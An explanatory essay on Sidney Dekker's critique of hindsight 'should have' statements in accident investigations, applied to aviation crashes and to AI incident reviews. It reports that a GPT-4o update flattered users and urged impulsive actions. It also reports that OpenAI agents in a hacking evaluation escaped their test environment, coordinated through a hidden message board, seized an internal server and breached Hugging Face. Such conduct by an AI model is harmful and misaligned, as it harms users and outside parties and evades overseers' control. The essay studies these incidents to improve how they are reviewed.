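# Sidney Dekker's critique of "should have" reasoning and its use in AI incident reviews

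## Dekker's argument and the research on hindsight behind it

Sidney Dekker studies human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines, procedures and one another. Much of his writing is about accident investigation, and its best-known argument is that investigators have to find out why people's actions made sense to them at the time. He argues that saying what those people should have done, which is easy after an accident, does not explain what they did.

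Dekker earned his doctorate at Ohio State University in 1996 and became a professor at Lund University in Sweden and later at Griffith University in Brisbane. He also learned to fly the Boeing 737 and worked part-time as an airline pilot. In 2002 he published his argument for researchers in an article, *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, and for working investigators in a handbook, *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*. He retitled the handbook's second edition (2006) *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, added advice on running a safety department, and devoted a chapter, *They Should Have …*, to the phrases he objects to. The third edition (2014) put the last two words of the title in quotation marks. John Allspaw, then a senior engineering executive at the online marketplace Etsy, called it required reading for software engineers, who also write reviews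 of their own failures.

Dekker used the method himself in a report for the Dutch Safety Board on a Boeing 737 that crashed near Amsterdam (Dekker, 2009). He put a section headed "A word on hindsight" before the sequence of events.

### Two views of error

All three editions of the handbook contrast two views of human error. In what Dekker calls the old view, accidents happen in basically safe systems because some people in them are unreliable and make errors, so the investigator looks for those people's wrong decisions. In the new view, error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system, so a finding of human error is the start of the investigation. For example, Woods and Cook recount in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the astronomer Maskelyne fired an assistant in 1796 because the assistant's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, studied the case and found systematic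 factors behind the imprecision.

In 2002 Dekker wrote that the new view was fifty years old and that most accident researchers already held it. He complained that, in practice, investigators go back to listing what front-line staff failed to notice and which procedures they did not follow.

Those staff work at what the psychologist James Reason called the "sharp end". Cook and Woods, in *Operating at the Sharp End*, define it as the people who deal directly with the hazardous process, such as pilots and surgeons. At the "blunt end" are the managers, designers and others who set the constraints and supply the resources. Dekker adds that the pressure to be on time and save money also comes from the blunt end. His example is the rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, where a commuter train passed a red signal and hit an express train head-on. Investigators blamed human error. It then came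 out that many drivers had passed the same signal at red in earlier years, that their union had complained about how hard it was to see, and that the trains lacked automatic brakes because of the cost.

On the new view, what an investigator should look for depends on local rationality, the principle that people do what seems reasonable given their knowledge, goals, attention and resources at the time. Dekker traces the principle to a 1969 work by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon and to *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 report by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues. Simon contributed the idea that no real decision-maker can take in every fact or work out every consequence, so people are rational only within limits. Whether an action was reasonable therefore depends on the information the person had at the time.

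Dekker calls this a very important empirical regularity, which research in his field has borne out since the mid-1940s. He also writes that an action has to make sense to the person or they would not do it, a claim that no observation could contradict. In practice, the principle is more useful as an instruction than as a finding. Investigators who follow it keep looking for explanations until the action seems reasonable, and they treat "complacency" or "negligence" as a sign that they stopped too soon. The principle also assumes that people want the work to go well, which is reasonable for pilots but not for saboteurs.

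### The argument

Dekker pictures an accident as a winding tunnel. The investigator stands outside and sees all of it, including the far end, while the people inside see only the stretch they are in. His argument is about what happens when the investigator tries to explain the movements of the people inside.

1. An investigation starts from the outcome. Without the crash there would be no investigator.
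2. Working back from the crash, the investigator comes to moments at which a different action would have led somewhere else. They look like forks in a road, and it is the outcome that makes them stand out.
3. The people in the tunnel did not know the outcome. They faced many possible continuations, with little time and several goals at once, and often the moment did not feel like a choice at all. They were carrying on with what they were doing.
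4. So the path they did not take belongs to the investigator's picture of events. Naming it leaves open why they took the path they did.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would or could have happened if something had been different. Dekker quotes one from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina. The investigators wrote that the aeroplane could have overcome the windshear if the crew had held the nose 15 degrees up, used a particular thrust setting and retracted the landing gear on schedule. Dekker grants that such statements may help in finding countermeasures, but this one does not explain why the crew flew as they did.

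A "should have" statement is both a counterfactual and a judgment about what someone ought to have done, or "failed" to do, given what is now known. Dekker lists both among four features of reactions to failure. The reactions are retrospective, because they come from people who know the outcome, and proximal, because they focus on whoever was closest in time and space to causing or preventing it. They are also counterfactual and judgmental. The word "failed" is both, since it implies another path and faults people for not taking it.

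Knowing the outcome also makes people's accounts of events neater. Investigators of a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, attributed the crew's errors partly to their hurry to land, and quoted cockpit remarks as evidence. Dekker objects that the remarks came from more than half an hour of flight, that each had its own context, and that the investigators themselves constructed the "hurry" that connected them. This seems too harsh to me, because the flight was almost two hours late and the first officer said they would have to "scramble to get down". The crew may well have been hurrying, but picking out remarks that fit this explanation is a poor way to test it, because the crew would look hurried whether or not they were.

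### "Should have known" at Bangalore

Dekker's worked example is the crash of a highly automated airliner on a golf course short of a runway in India. According to Dekker, the manufacturer said afterwards that the crew "should have known they were in open descent mode". He does not name the flight or give a source for the remark. The details match Indian Airlines flight 605, an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore on 14 February 1990, killing 92 of the 146 people aboard.

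The US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Airbus A320-231*, explains that in open descent mode the engines idle, and the aircraft keeps its speed only if the nose goes up or down by the right amount. The flight director, a set of bars on the display, shows that amount to a pilot flying by hand. A pilot who does not follow the bars can lose a great deal of speed, and this pilot was not following them.

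No one knows for certain how the aircraft came to be in open descent. The pilot flying was a captain on the first of ten check flights, and he had asked for a descent rate of 700 feet per minute. Bhat (1990), the judge who led the inquiry, did not settle on a cause in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN*. The Indian government thought the check pilot had most probably turned the altitude knob instead of the nearby vertical-speed knob, selecting an altitude of 700 feet, well below the runway. Airbus, in its briefing *A320 Accident*, proposed a different slip with the altitude knob.

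The "should have known" remark looks odd because the cockpit recording shows that the crew did know. About 24 seconds before impact, and 11 seconds after the mode engaged, the check pilot said they were descending in idle open descent. Bhat therefore blamed the pilots for not moving the throttles "in spite of knowing" the mode, which replaced the claim that they should have known with the claim that they should have acted. He attributed the entire crash to "what the pilots did not do" in a span of 25 seconds. He listed three actions, any of which would have prevented it, and the government added a fourth.

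Dekker did not work the case through, but the record partly explains why two pilots who knew the mode left the engines at idle. A320 crews learn to switch off both flight directors on a visual approach, because the engines stay at idle until both are off and the automatic thrust goes back to holding the target speed. The flying pilot switched his off within about a second of hearing the mode named. The check pilot asked whether he wanted the flight directors off, and then said, "But you did not put off mine." The second flight director stayed on. It is unclear whether the check pilot pressed the button, as some passages in the inquiry's findings suggest he did and others suggest he did not.

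The crew did respond, with the remedy they had been trained to use, which is one of the three actions on Bhat's list. Neither pilot mentioned the speed, which fell from 132 knots to 106. Bhat found the A320's low-speed display excellent, but that finding concerns availability, meaning that the information was physically there. Dekker, following Woods, separates availability from observability, which is whether people doing those tasks could in practice have noticed and understood the information. These two pilots were busy with a flight director that would not switch off. The thrust levers on an A320 stay still when the automatic system cuts power, so the pilots had no lever movement to alert them. Airbus noted that the trainee had stopped acting as captain and the check pilot had stopped acting as first officer, which may be why neither took charge of the problem.

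Parts of that account are conjecture, but it identifies things someone could change, and Airbus changed some of them. Turning the altitude knob at that stage of a descent no longer puts the aircraft into idle open descent, and a voice now calls out "Speed, speed, speed" when the aircraft gets too slow.

### The experiments on hindsight

Dekker draws on a claim from psychology that knowing an outcome changes how people see what led up to it. He cites Fischhoff (1975), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so most of these readers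 got a false ending. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage.

In one run, students who weren't told the ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, people who believed the reported outcome had happened rated it as more likely. The average shift was 10.8 percentage points.

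The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One line in the passage said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated that line's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those given no ending. An accident investigator makes much the same kind of judgment when deciding which cockpit indications were "critical".

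A shift of this sort is not necessarily a mistake. Fischhoff conceded that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was, and that nobody can say what the right probability is for a unique war. His two follow-up experiments give better evidence of bias. In one, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as they would have without it. This instruction barely helped, and their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who had never seen an ending. In the other, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Guessing how events looked to people who did not know the outcome is very close to an investigator's task. Psychologists now call the effect hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was.

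Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's (1975) experiment, in which students tried to ignore the ending, have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations on their judgements. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though an exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The online replication record for Fischhoff (1975) also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024). Like Seda's study, it looked at depressive symptoms, and the two may not be independent. The effect in short historical vignettes could be much smaller than the 1975 numbers suggest.

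A study of professionals is more relevant to incident reviews. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 real cases that had ended in injury. They wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. The reviewers, who did not know the study's purpose, judged each case by their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. The experts showed outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when its result was bad, even though they were judging the kind of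 work they did themselves.

A permanent injury may hint at worse care than the summary describes, but that seems too weak a reason for a difference of about 30 points in the ratings. The study's main limit is that it doesn't establish which ratings were correct. Some of the care may have been poor whatever happened to the patient.

The experiments likewise give a reason to distrust "should have" statements in general when they come from someone who knows the outcome, but they do not show that any particular statement is false. The core of Dekker's argument does not depend on the experiments. Even if hindsight bias turned out to be tiny, saying what people should have done would not explain what they did. The Bangalore crash is a clear example. A rule prohibited idle open descent below 1,000 feet, whether or not a crash followed, and the aircraft entered that mode at 512 feet. It is true that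 the crew should not have been in it, but this does not explain how they got there, since most probably nobody meant to select it.

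## Finding "should have" statements in a report and deciding which to keep

A word search finds most "should have" statements. In *They Should Have …*, Dekker lists five phrases to look for: "they shouldn't have", "they could have", "they didn't", "they failed to" and "if only they had". He calls them all counterfactuals, but "they failed to" deserves more suspicion than "they didn't", because it nearly always carries a judgement, while "they didn't" may introduce a plain fact.

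Some verdicts contain none of the five. One of Dekker's cases in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* is a VIP jet that pitched violently during its descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seatbelts. The pilots had supposedly "ignored" a warning light that had been on for months. "Ignored" suggests that they disregarded an instruction, but no checklist covered the light and no manual gave the remedy, which was to slow to below 260 knots.

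Psychological labels can also hide a judgement behind what sounds like a diagnosis. Dekker points out that "loss of situation awareness" only measures the gap between what the investigator knows now and what the crew knew then. He contrasts it with the official account of an airliner that hit a seawall at Boston in 1973, before the label existed. The investigators wrote that the first officer was preoccupied with his flight director, at the expense of altitude, heading and airspeed. Other people can check that claim against the evidence from the flight much more easily than they could check whether he had "lost situation awareness".

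Johan Bergström, who runs a master's programme in human factors at Lund University, adds words of praise and blame to the list. In a video transcribed by the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, he goes through the conclusions of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed on the runway at San Francisco in July 2013. He picks out "mismanaged", "insufficient" and "appropriately". The NTSB applied the last word to flight attendants who began an evacuation when they found a fire, but approval explains their behaviour no better than blame would.

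Bergström also objects to the finding that the crew "did not initiate" a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) until the aircraft was below 100 feet. He seems to go too far here, because the finding gives the order of events. The crew noticed that they were low and slow, and began the go-around when the aircraft could no longer complete it. Any explanation of the delay has to start from that fact. A phrase like "did not" is a reason to check whether the investigators went on to explain why.

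### What the investigator measured the action against

A "should have" statement usually relies on a standard that the investigator chose afterwards. Dekker describes three: a written procedure, data that was present at the time, and good practice in the profession. Noting the standard in the margin helps because each one leaves a different question unanswered.

The Cali crash is an example of the first. One pilot made an entry in the flight computer without verifying it or getting the other pilot's approval, contrary to the airline's procedures, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Dekker objects that people also depart from procedure on ordinary days, so the departure cannot by itself explain why this flight crashed. An investigator would want to know how often other crews skipped the check and what made the wrong entry easy to make. At Cali, the approach chart marked a beacon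 called Rozo with the letter R, but typing R into the computer brought up a different beacon, near Bogotá.

Dekker's example for data that was present is a submission to the same investigation by Boeing, the manufacturer. Boeing listed the indications that the aircraft was turning left: a curved path on the map display, a bank of about 16 degrees on the attitude display, a course needle displaced to the right and moving heading indicators. Boeing was trying to show that this data was available, but the list does not fully establish even that, because the map would have shown the curve "if selected" and one further indication depended on a beacon that the crew "may have tuned".

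Observability, meaning whether the crew could in practice have noticed the turn, takes more work to establish. An investigator would have to find out which display each pilot had selected, where their attention was in those seconds, and whether a turn would have looked wrong to pilots who had just asked the computer for a new course. An investigator can fairly write "The data was there" if the next sentences address these points.

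Good practice is the vaguest of the three standards. Dekker remarks that "good airmanship" can include any behaviour that no procedure or instrument reading covers. After an operation on the wrong limb, someone will cite the rule that surgeons must make sure they have the right limb. Presumably every surgeon involved already accepted that rule, so citing it does not explain how the mix-up happened.

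The NTSB's sentence about the windshear crash of USAir flight 1016 at Charlotte is harder to classify because it has the form "could have" but does not blame anyone. Dekker calls the conditions in such sentences "minute and often utopian", but if the calculation is right, escape was physically possible, which matters to anyone who designs windshear training. The sentence therefore belongs with the countermeasures. For the explanation, the investigator needs to answer the questions Dekker sets out in *Put Data in Context*, a chapter of the handbook's second edition: how the world looked to the crew, which cues reached them and when, and what goals they were probably pursuing.

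### Marking up OpenAI's sycophancy review

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company gave no reason for either of these judgements.

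The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had criticised that statement as "relatively thin". He was delighted with the longer review that followed on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good outage postmortem. The marks below are this report's own application of Dekker's method, which he wrote for accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine.

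| OpenAI's words | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "this was the wrong call" | Judgement | It grades the decision by its result. |
| "we should've paid closer attention" | Judgement | It names another path but gives no reason for the one taken. |
| "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" | Explanation | It gives the ground on which staff decided to launch. |
| "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy" | Explanation | Despite the "didn't", it describes what the decision-makers had to go on. |
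| "we're integrating sycophancy evaluations into that process" | Recommendation | It changes a condition for the next launch. |

OpenAI says it should have paid attention when some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Looking back, the company writes that these assessments "were hinting at something important", but its own account makes the hint sound faint. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The people who decided had access to the testers' concerns, but it is much less clear that anyone could have recognised them as a warning about sycophancy.

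OpenAI mostly explains its decision by describing the choice as it looked before the launch, which was whether to hold back an update with good results because of subjective remarks alone. The company had released five major updates to the model in about a year, but it does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about the ones that turned out well. If they often had, discounting the remarks was reasonable. If they almost never had, the decision is harder to understand and the review needs to say more. How often this happened also matters for the remedy, because OpenAI now commits to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B tests look good. If testers are usually uneasy about something, staff will need a way to tell which remarks should stop a launch.

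Sentences marked as explanation need checking too. In a review of psychological research on counterfactual thinking, Byrne (2016) notes that people use counterfactuals such as "if I had known" to justify bad outcomes and to manage impressions, including in accident safety reports. "We had no test for it" can be true and also be a convenient excuse. A reader would want to know why OpenAI had no such test when it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in this model "for a while". OpenAI says its research on related problems had not yet become part of the deployment process, but this leaves open why it hadn't.

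### The objection that causes are counterfactual too

A report with every counterfactual removed would explain little. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event depends causally on an earlier one when both happened and the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. To judge this, one considers situations as similar as possible to the actual one, except that the earlier event did not happen.

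Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, built an accident-investigation method called Why-Because Analysis on this test. Analysts list possible causal factors, identify the accident event, and ask for each factor whether the accident would still have happened without it. If it would not have, they use the same test to find what that factor depended on, and work backwards until they have a graph of causes. *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions* (2024) describes a similar basis for historians' explanations, placing counterfactuals "at the heart of explanations".

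Dekker himself relies on Lewis's test. After the Cali crash, the Colombian aviation authority blamed the crew's use of automation, among other things, while the airline blamed the air traffic controller, the navigation database and the lack of radar coverage. Dekker says both were right about the factors they named. "Make any one of these factors go away", he writes, and events would probably have gone differently. He calls the factors behind an accident "necessary and only jointly sufficient", and a necessary factor is one without which the accident would not have happened. The crew's actions meet that test, as the missing radar does, so a counterfactual about the crew helps to explain the crash. Dekker therefore cannot also maintain that it "explains nothing about what actually happened".

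It does not explain the crew, and this is the part of Dekker's argument that survives. An investigator has two things to account for, the accident and the action that contributed to it, and each needs its own counterfactual:

- **For the accident:** if the crew had acted differently, would the aircraft still have crashed? If not, their action was one of its causes.
- **For the action:** if some condition had been different, such as a display, a deadline or a habit at the airline, would the crew still have acted as they did? If so, that condition does not explain the action, at least on its own. If not, it is part of the explanation.

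A "should have" statement replaces the action that was taken with a better one but leaves the conditions unchanged. It doesn't explain the original action, so it cannot be used to test an explanation.

Judged this way, one of the Asiana conclusions that Bergström rejects looks like good work. The NTSB wrote that if the airline had not informally let the monitoring pilot keep his flight director on during visual approaches, he would probably have switched off both flight directors, which would have corrected the unintended loss of automatic speed control. (At Bangalore, too, a flight director that stayed on kept the engines at idle.) The NTSB changed a condition, predicted a different action and identified something an airline can fix, though Bergström treats the conclusion as a story about a parallel universe. It may still be wrong, and one could check it by looking at what pilots do at airlines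 that require both flight directors to be switched off.

When a report says what someone would have done under some condition, the investigator must be able to establish that condition separately from the action. "If the crew had been more careful, they would have checked the entry" has the right form, but it explains nothing if the only evidence of carelessness is that they did not check. Evidence about people is also limited because nobody can put the same crew back in the same moment. The nearest substitute for pilots is a simulator, whereas developers can sometimes rerun an AI model from a recorded point.

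### Whether flight 1549 could have returned

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after taking off from New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB's 2010 report describes simulator trials that tested whether the aircraft could have reached a runway.

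Pilots who knew they would lose thrust flew 20 simulator runs, each starting just before the loss, and the investigators discarded five for bad data or simulator malfunctions. In eight of the remaining 15, the pilot turned for an airport immediately and landed successfully. Five of seven attempts succeeded on LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six on its runway 22, and one of two at Teterboro in New Jersey. The NTSB noted that an immediate turn left out the time a real crew needs to recognise a bird strike and decide what to do. In one run, the pilot therefore waited 35 seconds before turning towards runway 13, and failed to reach it.

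CBS News reported the findings under the headline "Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia", although its first sentence added that ditching was the better choice. The headline is true of a pilot who knows at once that both engines no longer work, and even such a pilot failed almost half the time. Psych Safety's *Local Rationality*, an article for people who run incident reviews, simplifies in the other direction. It says the returns succeeded until the delay was added and then the plane crashed, which omits the failures without a delay and the fact that only one run included a delay.

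One run is weak evidence, but figures from the engine-failure checklist support the result. The checklist gave an average descent rate of 1,600 feet per minute and a glide of up to 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. At those rates, an aircraft would lose about 930 feet of height and more than two miles of range in 35 seconds, and this one never got above about 3,060 feet.

The trials test whether a different action would have brought the aircraft to a runway. The best evidence for why the captain chose as he did is his interviews. He told investigators that he judged a return impossible given the aircraft's position, height, speed and heading, and the time already spent stabilising it and analysing the problem. He called turning back an "irrevocable choice", since an aircraft that fell short would have nowhere else to land, and he was confident of a water landing. Those reasons imply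 that he might have turned back if he had been sure of reaching the runway, so uncertainty about the glide is a plausible part of the explanation. However, he gave them after a celebrated success, and they may be tidier than his thoughts at the time.

The NTSB's account also shows that changing the checklist could help the next crew. Airbus had designed it for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet and had not considered one at low altitude. The two pilots ran out of time during the first of its three parts, and the instructions for ditching were in the third. The counterfactual question of what they would have done with a shorter checklist is therefore worth keeping.

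### Whether "if only" helps people learn

Dekker allows "if only" statements for choosing countermeasures, but experiments suggest that even there, their value depends on what they are about. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim (1999) wrote a story about a lawnmower factory where a new product had made the assembly line uneven. A worker named Paul reached up the line to start on a mower early, lost his balance and knocked the mower onto some delicate instruments. When 54 undergraduates compared remedies, only 13 per cent rated changing the workers above changing the work environment.

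The researchers then asked 58 management students to complete a sentence beginning "If only" before choosing a remedy. Of those who wrote about the worker's action, 56 per cent proposed changing the workers, compared with 13 per cent of those who wrote about the assembly line. Among 93 museum visitors who picked from ready-made options, the figures were 49 and 21 per cent. But people who already blamed Paul might have given both answers for that reason.

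To rule that out, Morris and colleagues randomly assigned 62 undergraduates to complete an "if only" statement about the worker, one about the assembly line, or none. The worker-focused plan was favoured by 24 per cent of those who wrote about the worker, 9 per cent of those who wrote about the assembly line, and 12 per cent of those who wrote neither. In a companion experiment, 73 students wrote about a remedy first, and their remedy had no detectable effect on which "if only" statement they then endorsed.

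This is decent evidence that the subject of an "if only" can influence which remedy people favor, but the effect is smaller than the first experiments suggest. The two groups that wrote an "if only" differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that wrote none. Even the students who wrote about the worker rated redesigning the line slightly higher on average than retraining. An easy precaution for a review team is to write at least one "if only" about the conditions before discussing remedies.

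Removing "should have" statements from a finished report may achieve little by itself. In a master's thesis at Lund, *Counterfactuals and their implications*, van Rooij (2024) gave people in aviation an accident report either with or without counterfactual statements about what had happened. He found no significant difference in how harshly they judged the operator or in how far they accepted explanations based on the wider system. A null result from one student project is weak evidence, but it fits the argument so far. Removing judgements without adding facts still leaves a report that doesn't explain why people acted as they did.

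"If only I had" can be more useful when it comes from the person who acted. In 2000 Morris and Moore published a study of reports that experienced pilots had filed after dangerous incidents, along with experiments in which college students flew a simulator. People were more likely to draw lessons when they thought about how they themselves could have made things go better. Writing a lesson in a report doesn't show that a pilot flies more safely afterwards, which is why the simulator experiments matter. A pilot also has some memory of what the situation looked like, which an outside investigator lacks, and can change their own behaviour on the next flight. Morris and Moore found that people learned less in this way when they were accountable to superiors in their organisation, as employees usually are when a company's incident review examines their decisions.

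## Reconstructing why a decision at an AI developer made sense

Many software firms hold blameless postmortems to try to remove the fear of superiors from incident reviews. In 2012 John Allspaw described how Etsy did this, drawing on Dekker's book *Just Culture*. Engineers whose actions had contributed to an outage gave a detailed account of what they did, saw, expected and assumed, and the company promised not to punish them for it. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* spread the practice further. It advises reviewers to assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Dekker goes further and asks investigators to find out what that information was and why the action seemed right.

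No AI developer's review is known to cite Dekker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarizes the incident examined below, does not mention him, so the application of his method to that incident is this report's own.

### Dekker's five steps

In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, Dekker sets out five steps for getting from raw data to an explanation:

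1. Lay out the events in order of time, in the language of the people who do the work and with as little psychology as possible.
2. Divide them into episodes, such as taxiing to the runway or approaching to land.
3. Find out what information was available to people in each episode.
4. Work out what they knew, what they were trying to achieve and where their attention was.
5. Only then describe what happened in the terms of human factors research, and link each term to the data that supports it.

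Dekker illustrates this with a crew that received an unusual request from air traffic control and chose an autopilot mode that pilots rarely use. In the first step, the investigator lists remarks and mode changes, including a pilot asking "What happened?" In the last step, the investigator applies the term "automation surprise", having justified it by showing that the crew had little practice with the mode and that the cockpit gave them poor feedback about it.

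Dekker's method still relies on some hindsight. He defines an event partly as a place where people could have changed the course of things, as judged "with your knowledge of hindsight", so an investigator uses counterfactuals to decide where to look. This seems unavoidable, since nobody can examine every minute of the work. But some of the events selected this way will not have felt like choices to the people involved, and the investigator has to explain why they saw nothing to decide.

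### Staff decisions before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that some of the company's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks before the breach.

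OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened by claiming that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The wording gets harsher each time, but none of these sentences explains why staff acted as they did. The outside investigation does little to explain it either, because OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and most of the relevant staff decisions came earlier.

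The table starts in late May, when OpenAI says its staff first saw the problem. Agents had been leaving each other messages on a shared internal server since 12 May.

| Episode | What OpenAI states | What one can infer | What only interviews or messages could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The observation did not reach the leaders of the July response in a form they could use. | What the team thought it was seeing, and whom it told. |
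| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym, found the message board and advised that the run need not stop. | They knew where the activity came from. | Why it seemed acceptable to continue. |
| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken over the server, and rebuilt it. Leaders did not know about the message board. Evaluations resumed. | Staff treated the problem mainly as a security flaw in the server. | Who approved the restart, and what they had been told. |
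| 17–20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer. An alert on 19 July led staff to connect the two incidents the next day. | Those who made contact did not suspect OpenAI's own agents. | Whether anyone else at OpenAI did. |

Information about the message board was available inside OpenAI before 5 July, because on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. OpenAI also kept the old server's storage, so the messages were presumably still there to read. It is less clear that the leaders of the July response could have noticed them in practice. Staff discovered the takeover while restoring the server after an outage. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a replacement running by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. They had found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised file repositories, plugins that could run commands and related changes to the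 settings, which together showed that someone had gained administrator-level control. That is a familiar security problem, and staff could apply the usual remedies without learning that agents were exchanging notes. The repositories may have held clues to this, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone examined their contents at the time. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, which would have given anyone who saw the failures some reason to think the repair had worked.

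Dekker treats people's actions as good evidence of how they understood their situation. The best example here is from 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced its break-in, when OpenAI contacted the company to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. This suggests that staff didn't suspect their own agents, because they would then have had a more urgent question. Similarly, in early July staff removed credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. These are sensible responses to a hole in a product, but they don't address agents that work together.

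The advice of 27 June is the hardest to explain. ExploitGym asks agents to find and exploit security flaws, so the on-call staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working normally. But they had also found the message board, which was not part of the exercise. Perhaps they saw that the agents were misbehaving but trusted the test environment to contain them. Or they may have thought that stopping the run was someone else's decision, since OpenAI says only that they "advised". OpenAI has published nothing that shows which explanation is right, and each would call for a different remedy.

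OpenAI describes the 7 July restart in a single sentence, without saying who decided on it or why. It may not have felt like a decision. If the evaluations had stopped only because the server was down, they could have resumed because it was back up.

### Questions for the people involved

For interviews, Dekker borrows from the psychologist Gary Klein, who spent years debriefing firefighters, pilots and nurses. Klein has people tell the whole story before they see any recording, because a replay distorts memory. OpenAI's staff have probably all read the company's report by now, and so have learned that the message board turned out to matter. Their messages and tickets from the time therefore deserve more weight than their recollections. With that caution, an investigator could ask:

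- **The team in late May:** What did you call the thing you saw, and whom did you tell? How often had you seen agents do something this odd, and what usually came of it?
- **The on-call staff on 27 June:** If you had described the situation to a colleague at that moment, what would you have said? What would you have had to see to recommend a stop? Who could have ordered one, and what would it have cost?
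- **The leaders of the July response:** What did you know about the alert of 27 June? What did you think the agents were trying to do?
- **Whoever restarted the evaluations:** Why had they stopped? What had to be true before they could start again?

The fifth step has to wait until someone answers these questions. "Coordination breakdown", one of the patterns Dekker lists, seems to fit a company in which one group knew about the message board and another did not, but an investigator could use the term only after showing that the two groups had some way of sharing such findings and that it failed. If OpenAI had never told anyone to report odd behaviour by agents to the security team, the term would not apply.

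### Whether reconstruction excuses people

Dekker argues in *Just Culture* that when a review explains why people's decisions made sense, they can still be accountable by giving a full account of what they did and helping to repair the harm. He also asks who has the power to draw the line between an honest mistake and misconduct, since the people who draw it often have an interest in the result.

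Critics think some individuals do need sanctions. The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that once a hospital has made it easy to follow a sound rule, such as washing hands, it should penalise staff who keep ignoring the rule. Marie Bismark and colleagues found in 2013 that 3 per cent of Australia's doctors accounted for 49 per cent of formal complaints. Complaints are a rough measure, because some specialties attract more than others, but a concentration that strong is hard to explain by working conditions alone.

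The critics are right that a reconstruction cannot replace a judgement about someone's conduct, but it does not rule one out. A manager can understand why the on-call staff advised as they did and still conclude that the advice was poor. Interviews might even make the advice look worse, for instance if they revealed that a colleague had urged the staff to stop the run. Wachter and Pronovost have in mind a person who repeatedly breaks a workable rule. To establish that, a manager needs the person's record over time, which a review of one incident does not provide. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest such a pattern.

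A more serious worry is that the company is reviewing itself. Dekker points out that people often have responsibility without matching authority, and this could be true of the on-call staff. OpenAI now lets staff who receive the most severe alerts end an experiment, and plans to clarify who may pause one, which suggests that this was unclear before. Blaming the on-call staff would then miss the managers who left it unclear. But those managers and the people above them also had their reasons, so an investigator could keep excusing people all the way up to the board. One way to stop is to ask who has the authority and money to change each condition, and to hold that person to account for whether it changes. This works only if the review names the roles involved, and OpenAI mostly refers to "a team", "responders" and "leaders".

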